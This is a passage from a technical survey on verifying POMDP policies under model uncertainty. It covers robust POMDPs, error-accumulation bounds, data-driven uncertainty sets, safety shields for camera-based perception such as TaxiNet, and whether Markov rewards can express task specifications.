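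A transition missing from the model can invalidate both kinds of result. Suppose a reflection occasionally produces a "conclusive" reading for the wrong side. The support then contains only the wrong state, and the shield lets the robot move into the hazard.

| Model compared with the real system | Certain avoidance | Almost-sure reach-avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Same possible transitions, wrong probabilities | Holds | Holds |
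| Extra transitions in the model | Holds | May fail |
| Transition missing from the model | May fail | May fail |

The robot can detect some transitions that are missing from the model. If it receives an observation that the model rules out, the belief's support becomes empty and the belief update divides by zero, so the robot can at least stop and call for help. But it cannot distinguish a false conclusive reading from a true one.

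For a guarantee with a probability threshold such as 0.99, the size of the model's error matters. A missing transition with a probability of one in a billion is enough to break an almost-sure guarantee, but it hardly changes the probability of satisfying a short task.

### How small errors add up

Suppose that at each step, the true distribution over what happens next differs from the model's by at most ε in total variation. This means that no set of outcomes is more than ε likelier or less likely than the model says. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a bound that applies here. The probability of any property of the first k steps differs between the two systems by at most

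1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ ≤ kε

We can see why by imagining the model and the real system running side by side. We can arrange the random draws so that both take the same step with probability at least 1 − ε. They then follow the same path for k steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵏ, and as long as they do, they satisfy the same formulas.

With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.095, so a certified probability of 0.99 may be only about 0.89 in the real system. Over 1,000 steps, the guarantee falls to about 0.36. To guarantee 0.98 over 100 steps, the designers would need to know every distribution to within 0.0001.

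Errors can accumulate as fast as the bound allows. A junction robot with a perfect sensor might never meet a hazard in its model but, in reality, slip on the wet floor and into the hazard in 1 per cent of passages. The chance of at least one accident in 100 passages is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, which is exactly what the bound gives for ε = 0.01 and k = 100. On an endless series of junctions, the robot avoids every hazard with probability one in the model but probability zero in reality. The bound approaches one as k grows, so it is useless for endless tasks.

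It also matters whether engineers measure the error for each outcome or in total. If an action has 1,000 possible outcomes and each probability is off by 0.001, the total variation can be as large as 0.5. Bian and Abate also warn that a simpler definition of "approximately equivalent" states, which several earlier papers use, is too weak, because under it the error in the probability of reaching a state can go to one in two steps, however small ε is.

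For many systems the bound is far too pessimistic. The junction robot, for example, takes nine readings and follows the majority. If the sensor's accuracy is 0.80 instead of 0.85, ε is 0.05 per reading, and the bound on the drop in the probability of success is 0.37. The actual drop is only 0.014, from 0.994 to 0.980, because one extra false reading among nine seldom changes the majority. Getting the smaller figure requires analysing the policy on the uncertainty set itself.

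### Does the error stay the same?

A robust POMDP replaces each known probability with a set of possible values, and the goal is to find the policy with the best worst-case performance. Researchers describe this as a game against an imaginary opponent, called nature, which picks the values that hurt the agent most. The fully observable version has been an active research field since the mid-2000s (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*).

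Nature might choose the values once, before the run begins, or again at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a delivery drone. A dented rotor blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, whereas wind makes the probability change from one moment to the next. Some cases fall in between. For example, a town may try several positions for the monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones and then settle on one.

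In a fully observable MDP, the best value is the same whether nature chooses once or chooses anew each time, provided each state and action has its own independent uncertainty set. The agent needs no memory there, so nature gains nothing by changing its choice. When the state is hidden, the agent acts on what it remembers, and nature can exploit that by changing its choice. The 2024 paper constructs a small robust POMDP whose best value is 66⅔ if nature chooses once and 65½ if it chooses anew.

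*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the reason with a rover that can take a short route across sand or a longer, safe one. The sand is passable if its grains are large and smooth, or small and angular. The rover measures grain size, then texture, and either measurement can be wrong.

Suppose the sand grains are large and angular, so the rover would get stuck. The rover enters the sand if it correctly measures "large" but then misreads the texture as "smooth", or if it wrongly measures "small" and then correctly reads "angular". Raising a fixed texture error rate makes the first case more likely and the second less likely. If the rate can change at each step, texture errors can be common after "large" and rare after "small", which makes both cases more likely. With deviations of up to 0.1, the policy's worst-case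 value is 0.8521 for fixed error rates and 0.8466 for changing ones.

The gap is small in this example and disappears at the junction. If the sensor's accuracy can lie anywhere between 0.80 and 0.90, the worst case for a robot that waits for a lead of three is 0.80 at every reading, because a false reading always hurts.

Whether nature moves before or after the agent can greatly change how well the agent can do. In a model from Grand-Clément's notes, one action leads to a good state with probability p and another does so with probability 1 − p. If nature can set p to anything after seeing the action, it can always make the agent fail. If nature has to set p first, an agent that tosses a fair coin to choose between them reaches the good state half the time, whatever p is. In an example by Bovy and colleagues, the best value is 30 when nature moves second and 150 when it moves first.

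A guarantee against changing errors also covers fixed ones, because an error that is allowed to change may also stay the same. The reverse is not true, so a guarantee for a drone with a dented blade, which is a fixed error, does not cover the same drone in gusty wind, where the error changes. For a given finite-state controller, the guarantee against changing errors is also easier to compute. Kraske and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for changing errors, but their method for fixed errors cannot run in polynomial time unless P = NP. On one small version of the tiger problem, the analysis for changing errors took 0.013 seconds, while the one for fixed errors ran out of memory.

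Finding a policy that satisfies a temporal logic formula against changing errors is harder. In *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026) study this problem for ω-regular objectives, a class that includes every LTL formula. They assume that nature chooses anew at each step and that every uncertainty set is a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners. Nature then needs to choose only among the corners, because randomizing over them produces every other distribution in the set. For example, if a sensor's accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.90, picking each end half the time is the same as an accuracy of 0.85.

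This turns the robust POMDP into a game between two players with limited views. The paper shows that any such game can also be turned into a robust POMDP, so known results about the games carry over. If nature sees the full state, deciding whether a policy can almost surely reach a target, or visit it infinitely often, is EXPTIME-complete, the same as when the probabilities are known. Almost-sure persistence and limit-sure reachability remain undecidable. Whether a policy can meet a given probability threshold is also undecidable, even for avoidance. If nature's view is limited too, nobody knows whether almost-sure reachability is decidable.

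### One policy for many models

Sometimes the uncertainty is a list of candidates, such as the places where an obstacle might stand. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, consider a finite set of POMDPs with the same actions and observations. One of them is the real one for the whole run, and the agent is not told which. Their method combines learning with verification:

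1. The tool PAYNT finds the model in which the current finite-state controller does worst. It merges transitions that many models share, so it does not have to check the models one by one.
2. Ten steps of gradient ascent adjust the controller's action and memory probabilities to improve its value in that model.
3. The loop repeats until time runs out and returns the controller with the best verified worst case.

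Improving the controller for one model can make it worse for another, so the worst-case value does not rise in every round, and the method may miss the best controller. But the reported value is guaranteed for every model in the set, because verification covers them all.

In the paper's small example, an agent has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It cannot see its position, but it can tell whether the obstacle is in its row. A controller optimised for one place hits the obstacle at least once on average when the obstacle is somewhere else. The robust controller, which has two memory states, hits the obstacle with a probability of at most about 2 per cent, wherever the obstacle is.

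The largest test had about 131,000 models. The competing methods could not handle that many, so they trained on random subsets of ten. The best of them achieved 64 per cent of the new method's worst-case value on the full set. When the new method was limited to the same ten models, it achieved 91 per cent, so less than half of its advantage came from training on more models. On another benchmark, with 1,600 models, training on ten gave a better worst case than training on all of them, probably because each method had only an hour.

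Experts may also disagree about which model is right. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, give the example of ecologists who propose different models of an endangered bird population. Their method makes the choice of model part of the hidden state, so uncertainty about the model becomes uncertainty about the starting state. A point-based planner then computes plans for different initial beliefs. A linear program finds the initial belief that is worst for the agent, along with the random mixture of plans that does best against it.

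A designer could instead give each expert's model a probability and solve an ordinary POMDP. The resulting policy maximises average performance but may do very badly in a model that seemed unlikely.

On versions of Rock Sample, the robust policy earned almost as much as policies designed for the individual models, and far more than a policy designed for the wrong model. But it took longer to compute. On a 3 × 3 grid with two models, finding the robust policy took about twice as long as solving all the models separately. With three models it took 18 times as long, and with four, 65 times. Even a bird problem with three states, three actions and three experts took 34 minutes. In the bird problems, disagreement about observations was generally easier to handle than disagreement about transitions.

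No method can find a good robust policy if the candidate models contradict each other too strongly. Suppose the junction sensor is right 85 per cent of the time in one model, but in the other its wires have been swapped and it is wrong 85 per cent of the time. The same series of readings then means "left" in one model and "right" in the other. Any policy that succeeds with probability 0.85 in one model succeeds with probability at most 0.15 in the other, and no policy can guarantee more than 0.5 across both. To do better, the robot would first have to test the sensor on an object whose position it knows.

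### How much error a given policy can tolerate

Often a policy already exists, but nobody has a trustworthy uncertainty set. Kraske and colleagues instead compute how far the observation probabilities can deviate before the policy's value falls too low. Allowing larger deviations can never improve the worst case, so the algorithm can find the largest acceptable deviation δ by binary search, computing the worst-case value for each δ it tries.

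At the junction, one can do the calculation by hand. A robot that waits for a lead of three succeeds with probability above 0.99 as long as the sensor's accuracy is at least 0.822, so it tolerates a drop in accuracy of 0.028. Waiting for a lead of four takes 1.5 more readings on average and raises the tolerance to 0.091.

Tolerance of errors in the observation model varies greatly between problems. In the tiger problem, a deviation of 0.0031, about the difference between an accuracy of 0.850 and 0.847, can reduce the expected reward by 5 per cent. In a 5 × 5 Rock Sample problem, a deviation of 0.1413 is needed for the same relative loss, and even arbitrary observations reduce the expected reward by no more than 35 per cent. Meeting the tiger carries a large penalty, whereas a rover that misjudges a rock can still collect others and leave. The largest model tested had 16,385 states and took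 half an hour.

The analysis can also show which errors matter. In a larger version of the rover problem, accepting a 20 per cent loss of value allows a deviation of 0.2. The extra errors make the rover take the longer route more often when the sand is passable, though it still arrives, and get stuck more often when the sand is impassable. In this problem, preventing false all-clears would therefore help more than preventing false alarms.

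These figures assume that observations with probability zero in the model also have probability zero in the real system. As with a missing transition, the analysis does not cover a damaged camera that starts to produce images unlike any the designers planned for, and the controller may have no rule for what to do next.

### How anyone could know that the true system is in the set

Engineers commonly build the set of possible models from data. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Engineers record many transitions, count how often each action in each state led to each next state, and compute a confidence interval for each transition probability. They split the permitted error probability δ equally among the intervals. With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval then contains the true value, so the true system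 lies in the set.

Splitting δ among many intervals increases the number of samples needed for each by only a small factor. A model with 100 states and four actions has 40,000 transition probabilities. For 95 per cent confidence in all of them together, each interval can have only about a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about four times as many samples per interval as 95 per cent confidence in a single one. High precision adds more to the sample count. Estimating one probability near one half to within 0.001 takes about a million samples.

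The certificate now contains two probabilities, as in "with 95 per cent confidence, the robot passes safely with probability at least 0.99." The 0.99 describes the robot's runs. The 95 per cent describes the data collection, and means that at most one data set in twenty would produce a set of models that excludes the true system. The junction designers found 850 correct readings among 1,000, so they are 95 per cent confident that the accuracy is at least 0.83. The policy with a lead of three needs only 0.822, so they can make this statement about it.

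Known structure can shrink the set of possible models. In an example by Schnitzer and colleagues, a Mars rover receives commands over two satellite channels of unknown reliability. The chance that a command arrives depends on these two reliabilities and, through known coefficients, on the rover's position. Estimating the chance separately at each position ignores the shared dependence on the two reliabilities. Their method instead combines the intervals from all positions into one region of possible reliabilities, which gives considerably tighter guarantees from the same data. If the assumed relationship is wrong, however, the region may not contain the true reliabilities.

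All of this depends on assumptions that no one can fully check from the data. As with any test, the samples must be independent and come from the conditions in which the agent will be used. The procedure also needs the true state at every step. The agent cannot see this state, so someone must record it by other means, such as cameras on the ceiling of a test hall.

An error large enough to matter can also be very hard to notice in operation. Bian and Abate show that if two systems differ by a total variation of d over a run, an ideal observer who sees one run correctly guesses which system produced it with probability ½ + d/2. In the earlier example, where errors of 0.001 per step could reduce a guarantee from 0.99 to 0.89, this probability is at most 55 per cent. Engineers would therefore need to compare many 100-step runs to detect the error reliably.

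Data are least useful for showing which transitions are possible. Schnitzer and colleagues note that existing methods for general temporal logic often assume that engineers know this in advance, because an interval that includes zero leaves open whether the transition exists. A transition that never appeared in the data may still exist. Designers can rule it out with a physical argument, or include it in the set and accept a weaker guarantee. For example, by the 3/n bound, 2,995 passages without a slip give 95 per cent confidence that the robot slips less than once in 1,000 passages. If slips are independent, the robot then has a probability of at least 0.90 of completing its next 100 passages without slipping. The designers can no longer certify that it never slips.

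## Guarantees when perception is learned

The junction robot's sensor gives only two possible readings, so its designers can estimate its accuracy with a thousand tests. Many agents use a camera and a neural network that turns each image into an estimate of the agent's state. One example is TaxiNet, the network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading angle.

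The errors of such a network are hard to model. The same position can produce very different images, depending on the light, the weather and the condition of the camera. There are more than 10^500,000 possible images, and nobody can write down how probable each one is. TaxiNet passes the image through 24 layers of computation, and a change in the light can change its estimate a lot. The errors also may not follow the bell curve that engineers often assume for measurement noise.

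### A table in place of the camera and the network

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoid modelling the camera and the network separately. They treat the two as one unit that receives the true state and returns an estimated state. They run the network on test images whose true state they know, and count how often each true state leads to each estimate. The resulting table is called a confusion matrix. Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the emission probabilities. For TaxiNet's estimates of heading, 11,108 images gave these results:

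| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 7,035 |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% | 2,101 |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% | 1,972 |

Păsăreanu and colleagues combine this table, a similar one for distance, the controller and a simple model of how the aircraft moves into a small Markov chain. The chain has five ranges of distance, three headings, and error states for leaving the taxiway or turning more than 35 degrees. A model checker can compute the probability of reaching an error state. The size of the tables depends only on the number of states and estimates, so the method works for a network of any size.

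The zero in the table means only that none of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left produced the estimate "right". By the 3/n bound, the true probability could be as high as 0.14 per cent. Păsăreanu and colleagues also computed confidence intervals for the probability of an error, but left out transitions that never appeared in their data. For one requirement, this computation did not finish within two hours for runs of more than four steps. They further assume that the test images are independent samples from the distribution of images the aircraft will encounter, and that this distribution never changes.

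### The conformal shield

Scarbro and colleagues designed a shield for a similar taxiing system in 2025. It replaces the network's single estimate with a set of states that should contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 0.95. They build the sets with a statistical method called conformal prediction:

1. Set aside test images with known true states that the network did not see in training. Here these were 15 per cent of 5,500 simulated images, or 825.
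2. Give each image an error score. In the standard method, this is one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state.
3. Find a cut-off that about 95 per cent of the scores do not exceed. With 825 images, it is the 785th smallest score.
4. In operation, put every state whose score is within the cut-off into the set.
5. Allow an action only if a shield built for perfect perception would allow it in every state in the set.

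The perfect-perception shield in the last step allows an action if the agent could still keep its risk of reaching an unsafe state within five steps below a limit. When the network is uncertain, the set of states grows. If those states require conflicting actions, the agent has no allowed action.

The 0.95 depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration images and the new image were equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent samples from one distribution meet this condition, but an agent whose new policy takes it to different states may not. In TaxiNet's table, the network recognises the heading in 70 per cent of images, given the mix of headings in the test data. If a new controller made the aircraft head straight half the time and right the other half, accuracy would fall to 60 per cent, even with every row of the table unchanged. The coverage of a conformal set is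 also an average over states, so a shield can lower it by changing where the agent goes.

In the setting that Scarbro and colleagues describe, the calibration data come from an unshielded agent that acts at random. They leave to future work a proof that each action the shield allows has an acceptable risk with probability at least 0.95, even though the abstract describes the result as "local safety". This guarantee would assume that the agent perceives its state perfectly after the current action. They also leave a bound on the risk of a whole run to future work.

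Their only theorem about whole runs assumes perfect perception. If the shield's limit on risk is λ and the agent cannot get stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 0.96, so it guarantees very little even without perception errors.

Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield in place, rebuilding the shield and repeating, but each new shield changes the data again. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses the same circular problem for an agent whose behaviour influences the people or vehicles around it. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) carries a guarantee from one policy to the next by bounding how much the update can shift the data. It also notes that adaptive methods, which adjust to shifts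 as they happen, generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for control. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) limits how far a new policy may depart from one already known to be safe, but assumes that operating conditions stay the same.

### The interval shield

Scarbro and Mangal avoid the problem of changing policies by estimating each row of the confusion matrix separately. A new controller may make the aircraft head right more often, but it does not change how the network responds when the aircraft heads right. Their model is an interval POMDP, in which the transition probabilities are known exactly and each emission probability lies somewhere in an interval. The shield works as follows:

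1. For each true state, count how many test images produce each observation. From these counts, compute a lower and an upper limit for each emission probability with the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact confidence interval for proportions.
2. Start with a set of possible beliefs, described by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each state.
3. After each action and observation, find the lowest and highest probability that the belief update could give each state. Consider every belief in the set and every combination of emission probabilities within the intervals. The results are the limits of the new set.
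4. For each action, find the lowest probability, over all beliefs in the set, that the agent is in a state where a perfect-perception shield would allow the action. Allow the action if this probability is at least a threshold β.

The exact set of consistent beliefs can become too complicated to store, because its number of corners grows exponentially with time. Scarbro and Mangal therefore use linear programming to compute a simpler set, called the envelope, that contains all of these beliefs. The extra beliefs may cause the shield to block a safe action, but they never cause it to allow one that fails the threshold.

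Their worked example has two states, and the true state never changes. The belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent then receives an observation whose probability is 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief in state 1 comes from the least favourable value of each quantity:

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.538

The most favourable values give the highest:

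0.6 × 0.9 / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 27/31 ≈ 0.871

If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it at β = 0.5 and blocks it at β = 0.6. An ordinary belief update using the midpoint of each interval would give state 1 a probability of 0.727, so a shield based on that single belief would allow the action at both thresholds.

At the junction, this shield can let the robot pass, but a support-based shield never does. Suppose the designers know only that the sensor's accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.90, and set β to 0.99. After three readings for left and none for right, the lowest belief in "left" is 0.985, so the robot must take another reading. A fourth reading for left raises the lowest belief to 0.996, and the robot may pass on the right.

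Conflicting readings no longer cancel out when the guarantee must cover error rates that change from step to step. After one reading for each side, the belief in "left" can be anywhere between 0.31 and 0.69, because the accuracy may have been 0.80 for one reading and 0.90 for the other. A robot with two readings for right therefore needs seven for left before it may pass.

### One probability for the data and one for the run

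Like other certificates built from data, the shield's guarantee has two probabilities. The first is the confidence that every interval contains its true emission probability. TaxiNet's model has 16 states and 16 observations, so 95 per cent confidence in all 256 intervals together requires about 99.98 per cent confidence in each.

The second is the probability that a run stays safe, provided that the intervals are correct. Let γ be the lowest probability that an action allowed by the perfect-perception shield keeps the agent in its safe set for one more step. Then

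Pr(the run stays safe for H steps) ≥ (βγ)ᴴ

At each step, the chosen action is acceptable in the true state with probability at least β. If it is, the agent stays safe with probability at least γ. Multiplying these probabilities over H steps gives the bound.

In the experiments γ was 1, so the bound was βᴴ. The table compares it with the share of simulated runs that did not fail. Runs in which the agent got stuck count as not failing, because a stuck agent has not left the safe set.

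| Benchmark | β | Steps | Guaranteed probability | Observed share without failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 0.85 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| TaxiNet | 0.90 | 20 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| TaxiNet | 0.95 | 20 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Obstacle | 0.95 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

A guarantee of 0.36 is of little use for an aircraft. Guaranteeing 0.99 over 20 steps would require β of about 0.9995. A shield that strict would probably block almost everything on TaxiNet, because the envelope is too loose. Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with a large sample of consistent beliefs and found that the envelope's lowest probability for an action was, on average, about 0.05 below the sample's lowest.

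The bound is also pessimistic because it assumes the full risk of 1 − β at every step. At the junction, taking a reading is safe whichever side the hazard is on, and only the pass is risky. If a robot takes five readings and then passes, with β = 0.99, the bound is 0.99⁶ = 0.94, but the robot's probability of success is at least 0.99 if the intervals are correct. A bound that added up the risks of the actions taken would be much more useful for tasks like this one.

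### Failures and stuck runs on four benchmarks

Scarbro and Mangal compared the envelope with four other shields. The first samples 500 consistent beliefs instead of computing an envelope, which is faster but can miss the worst case. The second tracks a single belief, treating the measured emission probabilities as exact. The third uses only the latest observation, and the fourth is the support-based shield. All five filtered the actions of the same kind of learned policy. If a shield blocked the policy's choice, the agent took a random allowed action.

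Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck. Shields with a threshold used the value of β that gave the fewest failures.

| Benchmark | Envelope | Sampled beliefs | Single belief | Latest observation | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 25.5 / 21.5 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 35.5 / 15.5 | 8.5 / 91.5 | 9 / 91 |
| Obstacle | 5.5 / 80.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 16 / 52.5 | 1 / 99 | 1 / 99 |
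| CartPole | Too slow | 0.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 |
| Refuel | Too slow | 0 / 100 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 97.5 | Too many supports |

The support shield has no winning region on TaxiNet, where it had a low failure rate but completed no runs. The envelope failed less often than the single belief on both benchmarks where it could run, but got stuck more often. The failure rates may be slightly too low because Scarbro and Mangal chose each threshold after seeing its results. Each figure also comes from only 200 runs.

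Even with the envelope, the simulated aircraft failed in a quarter of 20-step runs. TaxiNet's images are often consistent with several positions, and no shield can recover information that the camera and network did not provide. A better network or a second sensor would probably help more here than a better shield.

The simpler shields do better when the aim is to complete as many runs as possible:

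- On TaxiNet, the single belief completed 63 per cent of runs safely at its best threshold, against 53 per cent for the envelope. Compared with the single belief, the envelope had about 10 percentage points fewer failures and 10 points fewer successes, and about 20 points more stuck runs.
- On Obstacle, the single belief completed 42 per cent and the envelope 31 per cent.
- On Refuel, a shield that used only the latest observation completed 97 per cent of runs and never got stuck, but failed in 3 per cent. The single belief completed 62 per cent and failed in 0.5 per cent.
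- On CartPole, the choice of shield hardly matters.

Whether the envelope is worth using on TaxiNet depends on what happens when the aircraft gets stuck. If it can stop and call a human, replacing ten successes and ten failures with twenty stops is probably worthwhile. But in another TaxiNet test, with intervals of different widths, the gap in failures almost disappeared. At their best settings, the envelope failed in 27 per cent of runs and got stuck in 19.5 per cent, while the single belief failed in 29.5 per cent and got stuck in 0.5 per cent.

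A shield can still violate safety if it treats measured probabilities as exact. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for shields that rely on single estimates of transition probabilities learned from data.

The simpler methods also take less computing time. On TaxiNet, one decision took 9 microseconds with a single belief, 21 milliseconds with sampled beliefs and 83 milliseconds with the envelope. All three are fast enough for a slowly taxiing aircraft, but this model has only 16 states. The envelope was impractical on CartPole, which has 82 states.

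Scarbro and Mangal also tested the conformal shield on simulated taxiway images from the 2025 work. With sets designed to contain the true state 99.5 per cent of the time, it failed in 12.5 per cent of runs and got stuck in 85.5 per cent. With sets designed for 95 per cent coverage, it never got stuck but failed in 75 per cent of runs. The envelope failed in 32 per cent and got stuck in 46 per cent, and the single belief failed in 47 per cent and got stuck in 15 per cent. The conformal shield probably blocks so much because it does not use earlier images and treats every state in its set alike. The comparison assumed exchangeability, so it does not show how much a change of policy would weaken the conformal shield.

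### When the light changes

Estimating each row of the table separately protects against a change in which states the agent visits, but not against deployment shift, which changes the emission probabilities. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, split Boeing's taxiway images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but 54 per cent of the dark ones.

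They then computed the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps. They assumed that it starts on the line, heading straight, with probability at least 0.9, and the figures are for the worst starting distribution that meets this condition.

| Light in steps 1–20 | Light in steps 21–40 | Probability of error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
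| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| All images in one table | All images in one table | 0.307 |

The single table overstates the danger in bright light by a factor of ten and greatly understates it in the dark. Its result is close to a long-term average. The accuracy figures imply that about 43 per cent of the images are bright. If that share of runs were entirely bright and the rest entirely dark, the average probability of error would be about 0.33. But an operator deciding whether to taxi at dusk needs the figure for the dark.

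A Clopper–Pearson interval accounts only for the error from using a limited number of images, so it doesn't protect against deployment shift, although Scarbro and Mangal present their intervals as some protection. For TaxiNet's overall accuracy on heading, a 95 per cent interval from 11,108 images runs from about 0.69 to 0.71, which excludes both the accuracy in bright light and the accuracy in the dark. Collecting more images in the same proportions would narrow the interval and leave both accuracies further outside it.

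Designers could instead use intervals wide enough to cover both kinds of light, but the shield would then block more actions. Or they could follow Watson and colleagues and build a separate table for each condition. Separate tables also give a bound when the order of the conditions is unknown. Suppose that in every condition, the probability of error during one period is at most ε, and that an error-free run ends the period in a situation that again meets the starting assumptions. The probability of error over any sequence of k periods is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. The bound covers only the conditions on the designers' list, so a system tested in bright and dark light has no guarantee in fog.

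### Errors that repeat

Combining all images in one table also makes the model draw the lighting afresh at every step, so a dark image is often followed by a bright one. In reality, an aircraft in the dark usually stays in the dark, and its errors come in long runs. Every POMDP whose state leaves out the cause of the errors has this weakness, because it treats each observation as independent of earlier ones once the true state is known.

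The timing of errors can matter more than their number. In simulated driving, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that detecting other vehicles more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75 per cent. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect on collisions. *The missing link* (2021), a safety case for perception in automated driving, describes how repeated errors about the position of an oncoming car can produce a wrong estimate of the car's speed and lead to a dangerous left turn. Engineers usually test the perception component one frame at a time, which does not show how often such sequences of errors occur.

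Taking another image may not help either. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check for patterns inside the network that are associated with errors. If an image fails the check, the system takes a new one. About 82 per cent of the test images passed, and among these the accuracy for heading rose from 70 to 76 per cent. Their model assumes that each new image passes with the same probability, so the chance of three failures in a row is 0.6 per cent. But in the tables of Watson and colleagues, when the aircraft was centred and heading straight, dark images led to the estimate "heading left" 621 times and to the correct estimate 499 times. More images in the same light would probably repeat the mistake.

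The junction robot shows how serious these problems can be. It waits for a lead of three, and whenever it passes, it estimates its risk at 0.55 per cent.

| Real behaviour of the sensor | Risk with a lead of three | Risk with a lead of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.85, independent errors | 0.55% | 0.0001% |
| Accuracy 0.75, independent errors | 3.6% | 0.015% |
| Accuracy 0.85, but at one junction in ten every reading repeats the first | 2.0% | 1.5% |
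| Accuracy 0.85, but every reading always repeats the first | 15% | 15% |

Waiting longer makes up for a less accurate sensor but barely helps when errors repeat. In the last two rows, the sensor still gives the right reading 85 per cent of the time, so test readings from different junctions would produce the same intervals as if the errors were independent. The interval shield covers mild dependence, because it allows the error rate to change with the history as long as it stays within the interval. But if the first reading is wrong and every later one repeats it, the error rate for the later readings is 100 per cent, far outside any interval around 15 per cent.

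The designers can fix this by adding the cause of the repetition to the hidden state. Suppose that, in the robot's model, the sensor is frozen at one junction in ten and keeps repeating its first reading there. Three readings for left and none for right then leave a 2.8 per cent chance that the hazard is on the right. After twenty identical readings, the chance rises to 11 per cent, because a working sensor would probably have made at least one mistake by then. A single contrary reading proves that the sensor is working, so five readings for left and one for right reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent. The designers would have to take several readings at each test junction and record them in order to find out how often the sensor freezes.

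## Reward functions as specifications

A certificate refers to a formula, but reinforcement learning trains a policy on rewards, so designers who want a learned policy to meet a specification need a reward function whose best policies meet it. Much of the field assumes such a function exists. In 2004 Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward, a single number the agent receives at each step.

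### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, meaning the current state, the action and the next state. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks such rewards can express. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and can convey it to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. Alice's task can take three forms:

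- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be optimal while every other policy falls short;
- a partial ordering of policies, for example with some great, some good and some to avoid;
- a partial ordering of runs of a fixed length, which can also rank different ways of reaching a goal.

For each form of task, "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an environment and a task that no Markov reward expresses. One example has two states and two actions, like a robot that shuttles between docks A and B and either unloads or does nothing at each. The robot should unload at exactly one dock, and either is acceptable. If a reward makes both "unload only at A" and "unload only at B" optimal, then unloading and doing nothing are both optimal choices at each dock. A policy that makes an optimal choice in every state is itself optimal, so unloading at both docks, or at neither, is optimal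 too.

The reward at one dock cannot depend on what the robot did at the other unless the state also records the robot's previous choice. With that record, the task can be expressed as a reward of 1 for each choice that differs from the previous one.

Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, Markov rewards could express only some of the sets, and the share fell as the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Tasks that Markov rewards cannot express therefore also occur outside contrived examples, although random tasks may not resemble the ones designers care about.

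If Alice knows the environment, she can use a linear program to find a suitable reward, or show that none exists, in polynomial time. But even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that works in all of them. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the 2021 theorem as if every finite environment had an inexpressible task. The original proves this only for some environments. The stronger version is false because in an environment with one state and two actions, a Markov reward can express every set of acceptable policies.

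### Five conditions on a goal

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories of observations and actions, so their result also applies to agents that cannot see their full state. A Markov reward can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

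- Completeness: for any two distributions, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third option, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

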